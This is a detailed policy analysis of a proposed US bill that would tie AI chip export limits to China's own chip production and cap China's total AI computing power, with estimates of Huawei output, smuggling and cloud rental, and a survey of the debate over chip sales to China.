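TSMC's dies could even account for every 910C Huawei makes in 2026. TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei, and each 910C needs two. Epoch AI's figures for late 2024 and 2025 are 300,000 single-die 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which would have used about 1.9 million dies if a fifth were lost in packaging. That leaves around 1.1 million, almost exactly what Huawei would need for another 430,000 910Cs. The 1.1 million is an upper estimate, because it ignores defective dies and any 910Bs that Huawei made with TSMC dies before late 2024.

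These chips do not count as indigenous if "fabricate" means making the dies, but they might if it includes assembling the finished chip. The first meaning is the usual one in the industry, and it fits the bill's purpose of measuring what China can make without outside help. But the production test itself refers only to chips "produced by an entity of concern". It is linked to the definition by the previous clause, which calls the test the "indigenous production threshold". An explicit reference in the test would make clear that the definition applies.

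The same question arises for memory, and the bill has no rule on components. The case for counting the 950PR as Chinese is the strongest, since SMIC reportedly makes its dies and its memory is probably Chinese too. If only the 950PR counted, the TPP limit would be 8,554, 38 percent lower than with the 910C.

### The rule against lowering the limit

Under section 3(c)(1)(E), the limit cannot be lower than in the previous assessment period unless the Secretary of Commerce gives four congressional committees a written determination that a reduction is necessary "to address a specific and identified national security threat". The committees do not have to approve the determination.

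This rule would matter soon if the 910C set the first limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to run out of stockpiled foreign memory for the 910C in 2026. If the 950PR then became the only chip to pass the production test, its lower performance would, without the rule, cut the TPP limit from 13,728 to 8,554 and halve the memory limit. The rule would keep both limits at the old level. American companies could then apply to sell chips with 77 percent more computing power than the 950PR and 2.2 times its memory bandwidth, far beyond the intended 10 percent margin.

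The interconnect limit would rise from 880 to 2,218. The bill does not specify whether the rule protects each number separately or the limit as a whole. If Commerce protected each number, the limit would gradually combine the best figure on each measure from every Huawei chip that had ever qualified.

There is a business case for the rule, because a company that designs a chip for the Chinese market needs to know that it will still be able to apply for licences when production starts. China also usually keeps the knowledge it gained from making a chip after moving on to another. This second argument is weaker for the 910C, because Huawei depended on dies and memory from abroad, so China may never have had the capability that the limit would reflect.

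Commerce could not easily use the exception to correct such a mistake, because an error in an estimate is not itself a "specific and identified" threat. The Secretary might, however, point to a particular military use of the chips exported because of the error. A cautious Secretary would have reason to start well below 110 percent, since raising the limit later would be easier than lowering it.

#### The conflict with total denial

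The rule also conflicts with the requirement to refuse all AI hardware when no Chinese chip passes the production test. If the 950PR set the limit one year and its production fell to 24 percent of demand the next, leaving no chip that passed, subparagraph (D) would require Commerce to apply a policy of denial to every application. But under subparagraph (E), the limit may "in no case" fall without a security finding, and a total ban is stricter than any limit.

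This could easily happen as Huawei expands its range. It plans to add two versions of the 960 in 2027, alongside the 950PR and 950DT. If it divided its output evenly among the four chips, each would meet less than a quarter of demand once Commerce counted any other supplier. A stronger Chinese industry would then lead to a total ban on American AI hardware, even though the bill is meant to raise the limit as Chinese chips improve.

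Either provision could reasonably prevail. Subparagraph (D) deals with this exact situation and imposes a licensing policy without mentioning a new "upper limit", so the rule in (E) arguably does not apply. But "in no case" is emphatic, and (E) covers any limit set under the whole paragraph. The usual principle that every provision should have some effect does not settle the conflict, because both provisions have some effect either way. Even if (D) prevails, (E) still applies when a weaker chip replaces a stronger one, and even if (E) prevails, (D) still applies in the first year, before any limit exists.

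Commerce could satisfy both by making the security finding and then refusing everything, but it would need a specific threat to cite. If it followed (D) without one, the protection might also disappear for later years, because no limit would have been in effect during the total denial and Commerce could start again at a lower level. Congress could avoid the conflict by stating which provision prevails, or by letting a chip that has qualified stay eligible for a set number of years.

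### No right to a licence

Even if Commerce left the limit unchanged, it could still refuse every application below that level, because nothing in the Act directs it to approve a sale (section 4).

Under Section 4, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to "decontrol or reduce export control thresholds" because of its findings. The drafters probably meant that Commerce need not loosen controls, but the wording is confusing because reducing a threshold normally makes a control stricter. A literal reading could even support the argument that Commerce need not replace an existing limit with total denial.

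Commerce would not have to raise the limit when Chinese chips improved, either, because the rule in (E) only prevents decreases. If Huawei's 960 passed the production test, Commerce could raise the TPP limit from 13,728 to 17,600, choose a number in between or leave it unchanged. The limit could therefore stay the same for years while Huawei's chips surpassed it.

The RTX Pro 6000 is below both the January 2026 thresholds and the moving limit, so its seller can already apply for case-by-case review and would gain no new right to a licence.

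## April 2026: the cap on total computing power and the conditions on sales

The moving limit controls how good each chip may be, but a buyer could still acquire any number of chips below it. Section 3(c)(2) therefore adds a cap on the total. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, Commerce must presume denial if a sale would bring adversaries' AI hardware above 5 percent of the hardware in the United States:

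(adversary AI hardware + the proposed sale) ÷ US AI hardware > 0.05 → presumption of denial

Adversary hardware means all hardware installed in China and the other countries of concern, whoever owns it, plus any hardware elsewhere that an entity of concern can use. An American carmaker's data centre in Shanghai would therefore count. The US total covers only chips "physically present in and intended for use within the United States", so it would exclude a Microsoft data centre in Ireland.

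The bill keeps the aggregate cap from Moolenaar's August 2025 letter but lowers it from 10 percent to 5. It also counts chips that Chinese companies use abroad, which the letter's cap left out. One early commentary incorrectly described the bill as having moved away from the aggregate cap.

The wording is unclear about sales made when China is already over 5 percent. The presumption applies when a sale "would cause" the total to exceed the cap, and an exporter could argue that a sale cannot cause something that has already happened. Under that reading, the cap would restrict sales when China is at 4.9 percent but not when it is at 20 percent. A court would probably reject this reading because it defeats the purpose of the cap. The drafters could remove the doubt by applying the presumption whenever the total after a sale would be above 5 percent.

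Commerce would have to do the calculation for each metric, so a sale could stay within the cap on computing power but exceed it on memory bandwidth. This makes the cap stricter than it looks, because Nvidia's newer chips have gained computing power faster than bandwidth. If the US stock consisted of Nvidia B200s and China had enough Huawei 910Cs to reach 5 percent of that stock's TPP, China would have 6.4 percent of the US total memory bandwidth and 7.1 percent of the US total interconnect bandwidth.

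### China is probably over the cap already

Two days before Moolenaar introduced the bill, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) put the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. By those figures, China has 20 percent of the American total, four times the cap, so Commerce would have to presume denial for every AI chip, including those far below the moving limit.

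The shares may have been out of date by then. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a similar figure for the US, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, but dates it to May 2025. Cluster data also tend to understate China's computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's Chinese numbers as a lower bound because they cover only systems that Epoch could verify.

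In a newer estimate from October 2026, based on customs records and data on Chinese production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. China therefore has about 14 percent of the American total. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that China's share of the world's AI chips is higher by number, about 18 percent, because it relies more on weaker chips.

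The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The bill, however, compares China's computing power with the US total, not the world total. If the US held 75 percent of the world total, as Epoch estimated for the same date, China had about 7 percent of the US amount, which is above the cap.

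| Estimate | US share of world | China's share of world | China as a percentage of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares quoted in April 2026 | 75% | 15% | 20% |
| Computing power added since 2022, by location | 72% | 10% | 14% |
| Chinese-owned computing power, end of 2025 | 75% | 5% | 7% |

The last row mixes two kinds of data, because the Chinese share is based on ownership. Epoch AI's *AI chip owners* notes that a company may build data centres outside its home country and that the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. The bill would count both smuggled chips in China and Chinese-owned chips abroad, so 7 percent understates the share it would measure.

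### How much smuggled chips add

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's total and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate's 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch arrived at the estimate in two ways. One starts with chips that went missing from legal supply chains. Prosecutors and journalists allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, about nine-tenths of them in two cases. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though in the indictment they explicitly place only $510 million worth in China. In the second, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's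 sites. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, and got a median of about 530,000.

The other method starts with the market inside China. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sold, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close, but neither rests on firm data. Epoch based its detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and took its vendor counts from a few newspaper investigations.

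Later evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz). In December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman) reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that much power could run about 1.1 million of them. The total computing power would be greater if many of the chips were Blackwells, which do more work per watt.

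Epoch AI's figures also make it possible to express the cap in chips. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3 percent of the world's stock, the world had about 22 million. A 75 percent share gives the United States 16.5 million, and 5 percent of that is 825,000. China had already acquired about 1.2 million through legal purchases and its own production:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | China as a percentage of the US |
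|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 7% |
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.5 million | 9% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 11% |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.8 million | 17% |

The low and high estimates of smuggling differ by 1.3 million, which is more than the whole cap. If China's total were near 5 percent, Commerce's guess about undetected smuggling could determine whether American companies sold anything. The cap is also small compared with the sales that the January 2026 rule allows. CNAS puts those sales at 850,000 H200s, enough to fill the cap even if China had no other AI hardware.

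China's share of the American total depends partly on whether its H20s count. Under the bill, they probably would not unless Commerce designated the H20 as AI hardware. Epoch estimates that China imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s before the April 2025 ban. Without those and smuggled chips, China would have had 5.9 percent of the American total, slightly over the cap.

If Commerce designated the H20, China's share of memory bandwidth would rise sharply. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's computing power, so 220,000 H100-equivalents is roughly 1.5 million H20s. Together they have as much memory bandwidth as nearly 1.8 million H100s. That is more than a tenth of the American total if the US stock has the same balance of memory and computing power as the H100. If Commerce wanted to allow sales, it would therefore have a reason not to designate the H20, even though leaving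 it out would exempt H20 exports from both of the bill's limits.

### Whether China could fall below 5 percent

China's percentage can fall even while its stock grows, because the American stock is growing so quickly. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up 60 percent of everything sold so far (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). If the American stock grows at the same rate, then:

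next year's percentage = 0.4 × this year's percentage + 0.6 × (China's additions as a percentage of US additions)

After a few years, the result depends almost entirely on new additions rather than the old stock. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States will produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026. If Chinese companies acquired 320,000 from all sources, as in the earlier example of the production test, they would add 4.6 percent of the US amount. China's percentage would then fall from 14 to 8.4 after one year and 6.1 after two, and would drop just below 5 in the fourth.

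The bill counts only chips in the United States, so the denominator for the cap should be smaller than 6.89 million, which is the output of American chip companies for customers everywhere. The US received 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to 何's report on the Epoch data. The same share of the whole year's output would be about 5.37 million B300-equivalents. China's 320,000 would be 6 percent of that, and its percentage would never fall below the cap.

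| China's additions in 2026 (B300-equivalents) | As a percentage of US additions | When China falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 (high end of Feith's range for Huawei alone) | 3.0% | Second year |
| 260,000 (Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone) | 4.8% | Fifth year |
| 320,000 (example with imports and smuggling) | 6.0% | Never |

These projections assume that China's additions stay at the same percentage of America's, but that percentage could fall. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. So China could drop below the cap within a few years if it had to rely on its own chips. Smuggling would delay that, as would any American sales that Commerce approved. All these estimates exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

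### Cloud rental

The bill would require a licence to give an entity of concern remote access to AI hardware. When Moolenaar introduced it, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad without a licence. The Biden administration had issued a restriction in its last days, Feith told senators, but the Trump administration withdrew it. Commerce issued its own rule on remote access in November 2026, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

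Section 5 of the bill defines remote access as a "foreign person" using an item over a network from another location. But the definition applies only "if the Secretary determines" that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Until the Secretary makes that determination, a cloud company would need no licence. The bill sets no deadline for the determination and does not specify whether it should cover a type of chip, a type of customer or a single contract.

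The term "foreign person" creates another gap. Existing export rules treat a company incorporated in the United States as American, whoever owns it. A Chinese company's Californian subsidiary would be an entity of concern under the bill's ownership test, but not a foreign person under those rules. Unless Commerce adopted a different definition, the subsidiary could keep renting chips without a licence.

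The definition also covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". As written, this phrase describes the customer, who is unlikely to log in to a data centre by accident. The drafters probably meant it to cover cloud companies that knew, or should have known, who was renting their chips.

The bill also leaves unclear whether a Chinese company that pays to use an AI model over the internet counts as having remote access to the chips that run it. One of the bill's certifications refers separately to "remote access to any model", which suggests that the drafters distinguished between using a model and using the hardware. If Commerce treated the two as the same, American AI companies would need a licence for every Chinese customer.

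Commerce would have to decide how many rented chips count as "accessible" under the cap. If a cloud company in Singapore has 100,000 chips and its Chinese customers use 10,000 on an average day, Commerce could count the 10,000 in use or all 100,000 that those customers could have rented. The wider count could include much of the American cloud industry before the licence requirement took effect and very little afterwards, because Chinese customers would no longer have lawful access. Counting chips in use would avoid that swing, but Commerce would need usage records from cloud companies in many countries.

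To enforce the licence requirement, Commerce would also need to know who each customer is and who owns it. A customer might be an intermediary that rents the chips out again, or a start-up in Singapore whose Chinese investors together hold 11 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without "know your customer" checks or something similar. The bill does not require the identity checks or job logs that Moolenaar's August 2025 letter proposed, but Commerce could impose them by regulation.

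### The certifications an exporter would have to make

Section 3(e) would require exporters to make five certifications when an application does not face a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires similar promises under its January 2026 rule for the H200 and comparable chips:

| Subject | January 2026 rule | SCALE Act |
|---|---|---|
| US supply first | Exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them; the applicant supplies supporting data | Same promise, with no requirement for data |
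| 50 percent ratio | Exports of a chip to China and Macau are at most half of US shipments since launch, by TPP | Exports of a chip to entities of concern anywhere are at most half of US shipments, by TPP |
| No military use | No military, intelligence or weapons of mass destruction uses; the applicant lists remote users from China and seven other places | Same uses excluded; the buyer must screen remote users, but the applicant need not list them |
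| Independent testing | A US-based laboratory checks each shipment in the United States and may test a sample | A US-based laboratory checks each shipment; no rule on location or sampling |
| Model weights | Cloud companies may not pass on weights to users whom the application did not disclose, or without BIS's permission | Same limit, with no mention of BIS's permission |

Unlike the SCALE Act, the January rule also requires applicants to describe the buyer's physical security and explain any changes to the chip's specifications since its launch.

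The 50 percent ratio would keep Nvidia from selling a China-only chip with exactly 110 percent of a Huawei chip's performance. The company would have to offer China a product that Americans also want, such as the RTX Pro 6000, and sell at least twice as many in the United States as in China.

The condition on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, would affect Chinese companies that publish their models. Alibaba, for example, rents out computing power and has released many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. In a licence application, Alibaba could not name everyone who might download the weights, so it would have to keep any model trained on the licensed chips private or train its public models on other hardware.

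The same certification bars cloud companies from giving a "prohibited party" remote access to such models, but the bill does not define that term. The January rule refers to specific lists and to military and intelligence users. If Commerce read "prohibited party" to mean any entity of concern, a Chinese cloud company could not offer the models to its Chinese customers.

### Whether anyone could check the promises

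McGuire argues that exporters could not credibly make some of the January certifications and that Commerce would struggle to disprove them. High-bandwidth memory is scarce, and its makers cannot quickly produce more, so extra chips for China are likely to leave less memory for other buyers. CNAS (2026) similarly describes AI chip production as "a binding constraint" on new computing capacity.

Nvidia's switch in early 2026 from making H200s for China to making newer chips for American customers supports this. The Institute for Progress adds that in October 2025 Nvidia reported an expected order backlog of $500 billion. With so many customers waiting, an exporter would find it hard to certify honestly that sales to China caused no delay.

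McGuire has the same doubt about military use. The most likely buyers include Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which have documented relationships with China's military and security services, and the Defense Department lists Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company". American exporters would depend on these companies to screen their own users, and Commerce has few ways to inspect data centres in China.

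In the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* could help with this. It describes a way to convert chip sales into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers they require. That conversion could show whether exports to China used parts in short supply, but not whether a particular Chinese order made a particular American customer wait longer.

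McGuire's objection is therefore strong for the promises about American supply and military use, but much weaker for the others. A laboratory can measure a chip's performance, and Commerce can check the 50 percent ratio against sales records. The limit on model weights is probably the hardest to enforce, because a company can copy the weights like any other file. The SCALE Act would make verification harder than under the January rule, since it omits both the supporting data and BIS's commitment to check.

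### The wrong cross-references

The certification requirement refers to "the upper limit established under subsection (d)(1)", but the upper limit is in subsection (c)(1). Subsection (d)(1) covers notifying Congress about changes to the metrics, and it contains the same mistake, referring to export control thresholds "established under subsection (d)". Both references would be correct if the present subsection (c) had once been (d), so the drafters may have removed an earlier subsection without updating the references.

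Because of the error, a literal reading of the bill would not require any exporter to make the certifications, since subsection (d)(1) sets no limit. Courts can correct a drafting error when the intended meaning is obvious, as it is here, and the House could fix this one with a short amendment.

Correcting the reference would leave a larger problem, because the certifications apply only to applications reviewed "on other than a presumption of denial basis". While China is over the 5 percent cap, every application for a chip below the moving limit faces that presumption. An exporter that overcame it could sell without making any of the five promises, unless Commerce added them as conditions of the licence. Congress could prevent this by requiring the certifications for every sale Commerce approves.

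## The dispute over tying exports to what China can make

Supporters of a moving limit argue that American companies could take business from Huawei without making China much stronger. A Chinese company that can buy a chip slightly better than Huawei's, and already has software written for Nvidia's chips, has little reason to switch to Huawei. Nvidia earns the revenue, Huawei loses orders that would have paid for its next design, and China gets hardware only a little better than its own.

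Some evidence supports the software part of this argument. Developers program Nvidia's chips through the company's own software, CUDA, and moving to another maker's chips can mean rewriting years of code. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Alibaba and Tencent were testing Huawei's chips, but that most large Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia's because Huawei's software was hard to adopt. DeepSeek's failure to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips also supports the argument.

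No government has tried a limit of this kind on AI chips, so the other arguments in the dispute rest on reasoning rather than results. The claim that sales would add little to China's AI capability assumes that each American chip would replace a Chinese one. If Chinese companies are short of chips, they will install both.

### The AI Frontiers proposal

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, proposed a similar plan two days before Moolenaar introduced the SCALE Act. It takes the Trump administration's decision to sell chips as given. Under the plan, American companies could sell chips that match the best China makes in commercial quantities, and the government would cap total sales to preserve a set American lead in computing power.

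The article presents this as a return to older policy. Until 2022, Washington generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. That year Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the aim was now to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in some of them. The Trump administration returned to a relative standard, but it compared the chips it approved with newer American ones, a practice Moolenaar had complained about.

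The SCALE Act is looser than this proposal on quality and much stricter on quantity:

| Proposal | Best chip American companies could sell | Minimum US lead in total computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar's letter, August 2025 | Marginally better than China's best | 10 to 1 |
| AI Frontiers, April 2026 | Equal to China's best widely available chip | About 8 or 9 to 1 |
| SCALE Act, April 2026 | Up to 10 percent better than China's best | 20 to 1 |

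AI Frontiers puts the current US lead between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, so its target of 8 to 1 would let China gain some ground. If the United States had 16.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, moving from 10 to 1 to 8 to 1 would leave room for about 410,000 more in China. But estimates of China's total range from 7 to 20 percent of the American total, or a US lead of 14 to 1 down to 5 to 1. The target would leave room for about 880,000 more if the lead is 14 to 1, and none if it is 5 to 1.

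The article acknowledges this problem and doubts that a yearly intelligence estimate, which the bill adopts, would solve it. American spy agencies do not specialise in commercial production figures, and a wrong estimate would affect a whole year of orders. Chips sold that year would stay in use for years after the government corrected the estimate. The article advises the government to decide in advance which error would be worse, and to choose a high ratio if it fears strengthening China or a lower one if it fears hurting American companies.

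### The case for selling more

David Sacks would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. As Khawam explains this view, sales preserve American leverage, while strict controls have driven customers to Huawei and Cambricon.

Jensen Huang argues that restricting American suppliers can give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow. This account of his argument comes from *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026), in which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times summarised a statement Nvidia prepared for his questioning by Congress in December 2026. Huang also accepted that the United States should get the best chips first and that the government should not permit every sale. His disagreement with Moolenaar is therefore partly about which sales to permit.

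Huang's point is a good argument against a low fixed limit. Huawei's 910C has more than five times the TPP of the H20, so under the 2023 thresholds no American company could offer China a data centre chip with comparable computing power. A moving limit would remove the protection this gives Huawei, at least on the American side.

A second argument, made in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, is that controls reduce the revenue that pays for the chip industry's heavy research spending. This argument is currently weak in Nvidia's case. Its licensed data centre sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 were $2.4 billion, about half a percent of the $500 billion order backlog it had reported a year earlier.

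Those who favour sales tend to make two conflicting claims: that Chinese chips already match American ones, and that sales would keep China from developing alternatives. If the first claim is true, the alternatives already exist and sales cannot prevent them. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* lists both claims and rejects them.

### The case for selling none

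Chris McGuire thinks the only sensible policy is to stop all AI chip exports to China. Khawam quotes his view that no policy can be at once "permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". McGuire was writing about the January 2026 rule, but the SCALE Act relies on many of the same promises from exporters.

Other opponents dispute that chip exports create dependence. CNAS (2025) argues that a chip is a one-off purchase, unlike electricity, which a utility can cut off. Once the chip is in a Chinese data centre, it runs whatever its owner wants, and developers can gradually replace the American software around it. CNAS points to American AI companies, including Anthropic, that have reduced their reliance on Nvidia. Anthropic's example shows that a well-funded company can switch, but Anthropic had good alternatives, and Chinese companies have had fewer.

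The think tank FDD (2025) adds that sales with full technical support would train Chinese engineers and speed up the development of substitutes, after which Beijing could end American access whenever it liked. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* compares the dependence argument to the ones business leaders made decades ago, before the United States lost its lead in other industries. The comparison fits exports of chipmaking machines better than exports of finished chips, because the machines help China produce its own chips.

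One can oppose sales to China and still support exports elsewhere. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, wants the United States to supply computing power to the world, "just not to China".

An issue brief from ICLE, a law and economics research centre, explains that how much a ban would achieve depends on when AI becomes transformative. If that happens within two or three years, China will have to rely on the chips it has by then, so limiting their number could matter a great deal. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry. The dependence argument holds only if the longer timeline is right, because American sales would take years to weaken Huawei but would give Chinese AI companies more computing power at once.

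### Fixed limits with enforcement

David Feith wants clear limits in law and better enforcement. In his June 2026 testimony, he backed the AI OVERWATCH Act together with bills on smuggling, cloud rental and chipmaking machines. The AI OVERWATCH Act sets fixed thresholds at two levels. According to Khawam, Congress would have at least 30 days to block a sale of chips like the H200, and Commerce would have to refuse anything more powerful. Commerce would also have to refuse any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and reached the lower level of computing power or density, which would stop Nvidia from designing new products to fit between the two levels.

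With a fixed threshold, Commerce doesn't have to estimate Chinese production, and a company can check in minutes whether its chip complies. Feith's emphasis on enforcement also makes sense, since smuggled chips probably account for about a third of China's computing power.

The thresholds could fall behind the technology, as the supercomputer limits did in the 1990s. They would stay in place for at least 24 months after the administration sent Congress a required AI strategy. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, its chips will overtake the H200 in computing power in 2027 and reach twice the H200's level in 2028.

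Feith rejects the claim that controls cause China to build its own industry. He cites solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail, where China came to dominate or supply itself without facing comparable controls. "Reducing controls would not prevent Chinese indigenization – it would subsidize it," he told senators. His examples suggest that Beijing pursues self-reliance even without such controls, but they cannot show whether controls make it try harder.

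Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers. He cites a $47 billion state chip fund that Beijing launched in May 2024. The fund came after the first American chip controls, but it was the third of its kind, so the timing supports both his view and the view that China would have built up its chip industry anyway.

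### What China did when it could buy American chips

The dependence argument requires Beijing to let Chinese companies buy. Since July 2025, events have tested that assumption twice, first with the H20 and then with the H200:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20, and Beijing later tells companies not to buy it |
| December 2025 | Washington allows H200 sales, and Beijing tells companies to pause their orders |
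| April 2026 | No H200s have arrived |
| May 2026 | Reuters reports that Washington has approved sales to 10 Chinese companies |
| August 2026 | ByteDance and Tencent receive the first deliveries |
| Early November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s wait in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China |

By the summer, American licences were no longer the main obstacle to H200 sales. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had been pressing staff to approve sales faster. *Nvidia H200 sales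 to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he sometimes did so over the objections of other departments.

Chinese companies wanted the chips. The most detailed account is a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for running the models.

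James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 H200s, but that most of these chips had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese companies could presumably still use them abroad. Beijing's restrictions may therefore do more to protect Huawei's domestic market than to deny Chinese developers American computing power.

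On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had no plans for further shipments. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The quarter's $2.4 billion in sales seems too low for 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Even at about $12,000 each, the price of the much weaker H20, that sum would buy only 200,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the figure of 600,000, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

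#### Bargaining or self-reliance

Early in 2026, some analysts thought Beijing was holding out for a better offer. McGuire told Khawam that the refusal to import chips was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", since Chinese companies badly needed the computing power. Beijing's choice of chips partly supports this view. According to a Washington Examiner article, Beijing barred companies from buying the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, a slower Chinese version of the RTX Pro 6000, but stayed open to the B30A, which Chinese companies could not match.

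The same choices also fit a policy of importing only what China cannot make. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Beijing has also guaranteed Chinese chipmakers a market. State-funded data centres may use only domestic AI chips, and centres less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed, according to Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24*. Bargaining for better chips would not require such removals.

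By November 2026 the self-reliance explanation looked stronger, because Beijing had kept most H200s out for almost a year while prices tripled. In *US-China: You Can't Addict Someone Who Has Their Own Lab*, an American Enterprise Institute article of 16 November, Scissors (2026) argues that Huang and others fail to grasp Xi Jinping's intention to reduce dependence and ignore his successes so far. The record supports Scissors on the intention, but the successes are more mixed, since the high prices for American chips suggest that Chinese ones are still not good or plentiful enough.

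Software also ties Chinese developers to Nvidia less than it once did. Huawei has planned a chip that could run code written for Nvidia's, and it reports more than four million developers on its own software platform, according to *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, from the partisan newsletter Dossier. Huawei's own count does not show how many of those developers have stopped using CUDA. Chinese developers can also keep using CUDA on smuggled, rented and older Nvidia chips, so new sales may do little to keep them on it.

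#### What this means for a moving limit

Beijing's restrictions on chip imports are a bigger problem for a moving limit than for the January rule. The H200 is clearly better than anything Huawei makes, which gives Beijing a reason to let some in. A chip that is only 10 percent better competes directly with Huawei's own products. The moving limit would allow exports of the RTX Pro 6000 no matter which Huawei chip it was based on, but Beijing has already barred a slower version of that chip.

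Important evidence on the other side comes from Reuters, which reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price. The card is a weaker Nvidia product that meets American export rules. If Beijing lets the orders through, they will show that American companies can sell modest chips to China in enormous numbers. However, the H200 showed that orders do not always lead to deliveries.

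### Weaker chips in large numbers

A buyer can make up for weak chips by using more of them, as Huawei does in its CloudMatrix system. AI Frontiers points out that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still run on H200s, so older chips can support advanced work if a company has enough of them.

How well RTX Pro 6000s can substitute for an H200 depends on the job. It takes two to match an H200's computing power, three to match its memory bandwidth and seven to match its interconnect bandwidth. The slow links between cards would hamper training a large model, but not running many copies of a model that fits on one or a few cards. The moving limit would therefore restrict training more than everyday use.

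If the RTX Pro 5500 complies with export rules because its TPP is below the 2023 threshold of 4,800, the 3 million ordered have at most the computing power of about 910,000 H200s. That maximum is slightly more than the 850,000 H200s that CNAS expected the January rule to allow. Like the H20, such a card would probably fall outside both of the bill's limits unless Commerce designated it.

China's shortage of chips also weakens the argument for tying the limit to the quality of Chinese chips. The Stanford study of the 1990s argued that controls are futile below the level of what an adversary already has. That holds if the adversary can get as many machines as it wants, but China cannot make nearly enough. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest chips this year, less than 1 percent of the computing capacity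 its American competitors produce. By Epoch AI's figures, the share is closer to 1.6 percent. Refusing to sell China a chip no better than its own would therefore still leave it with less computing power.

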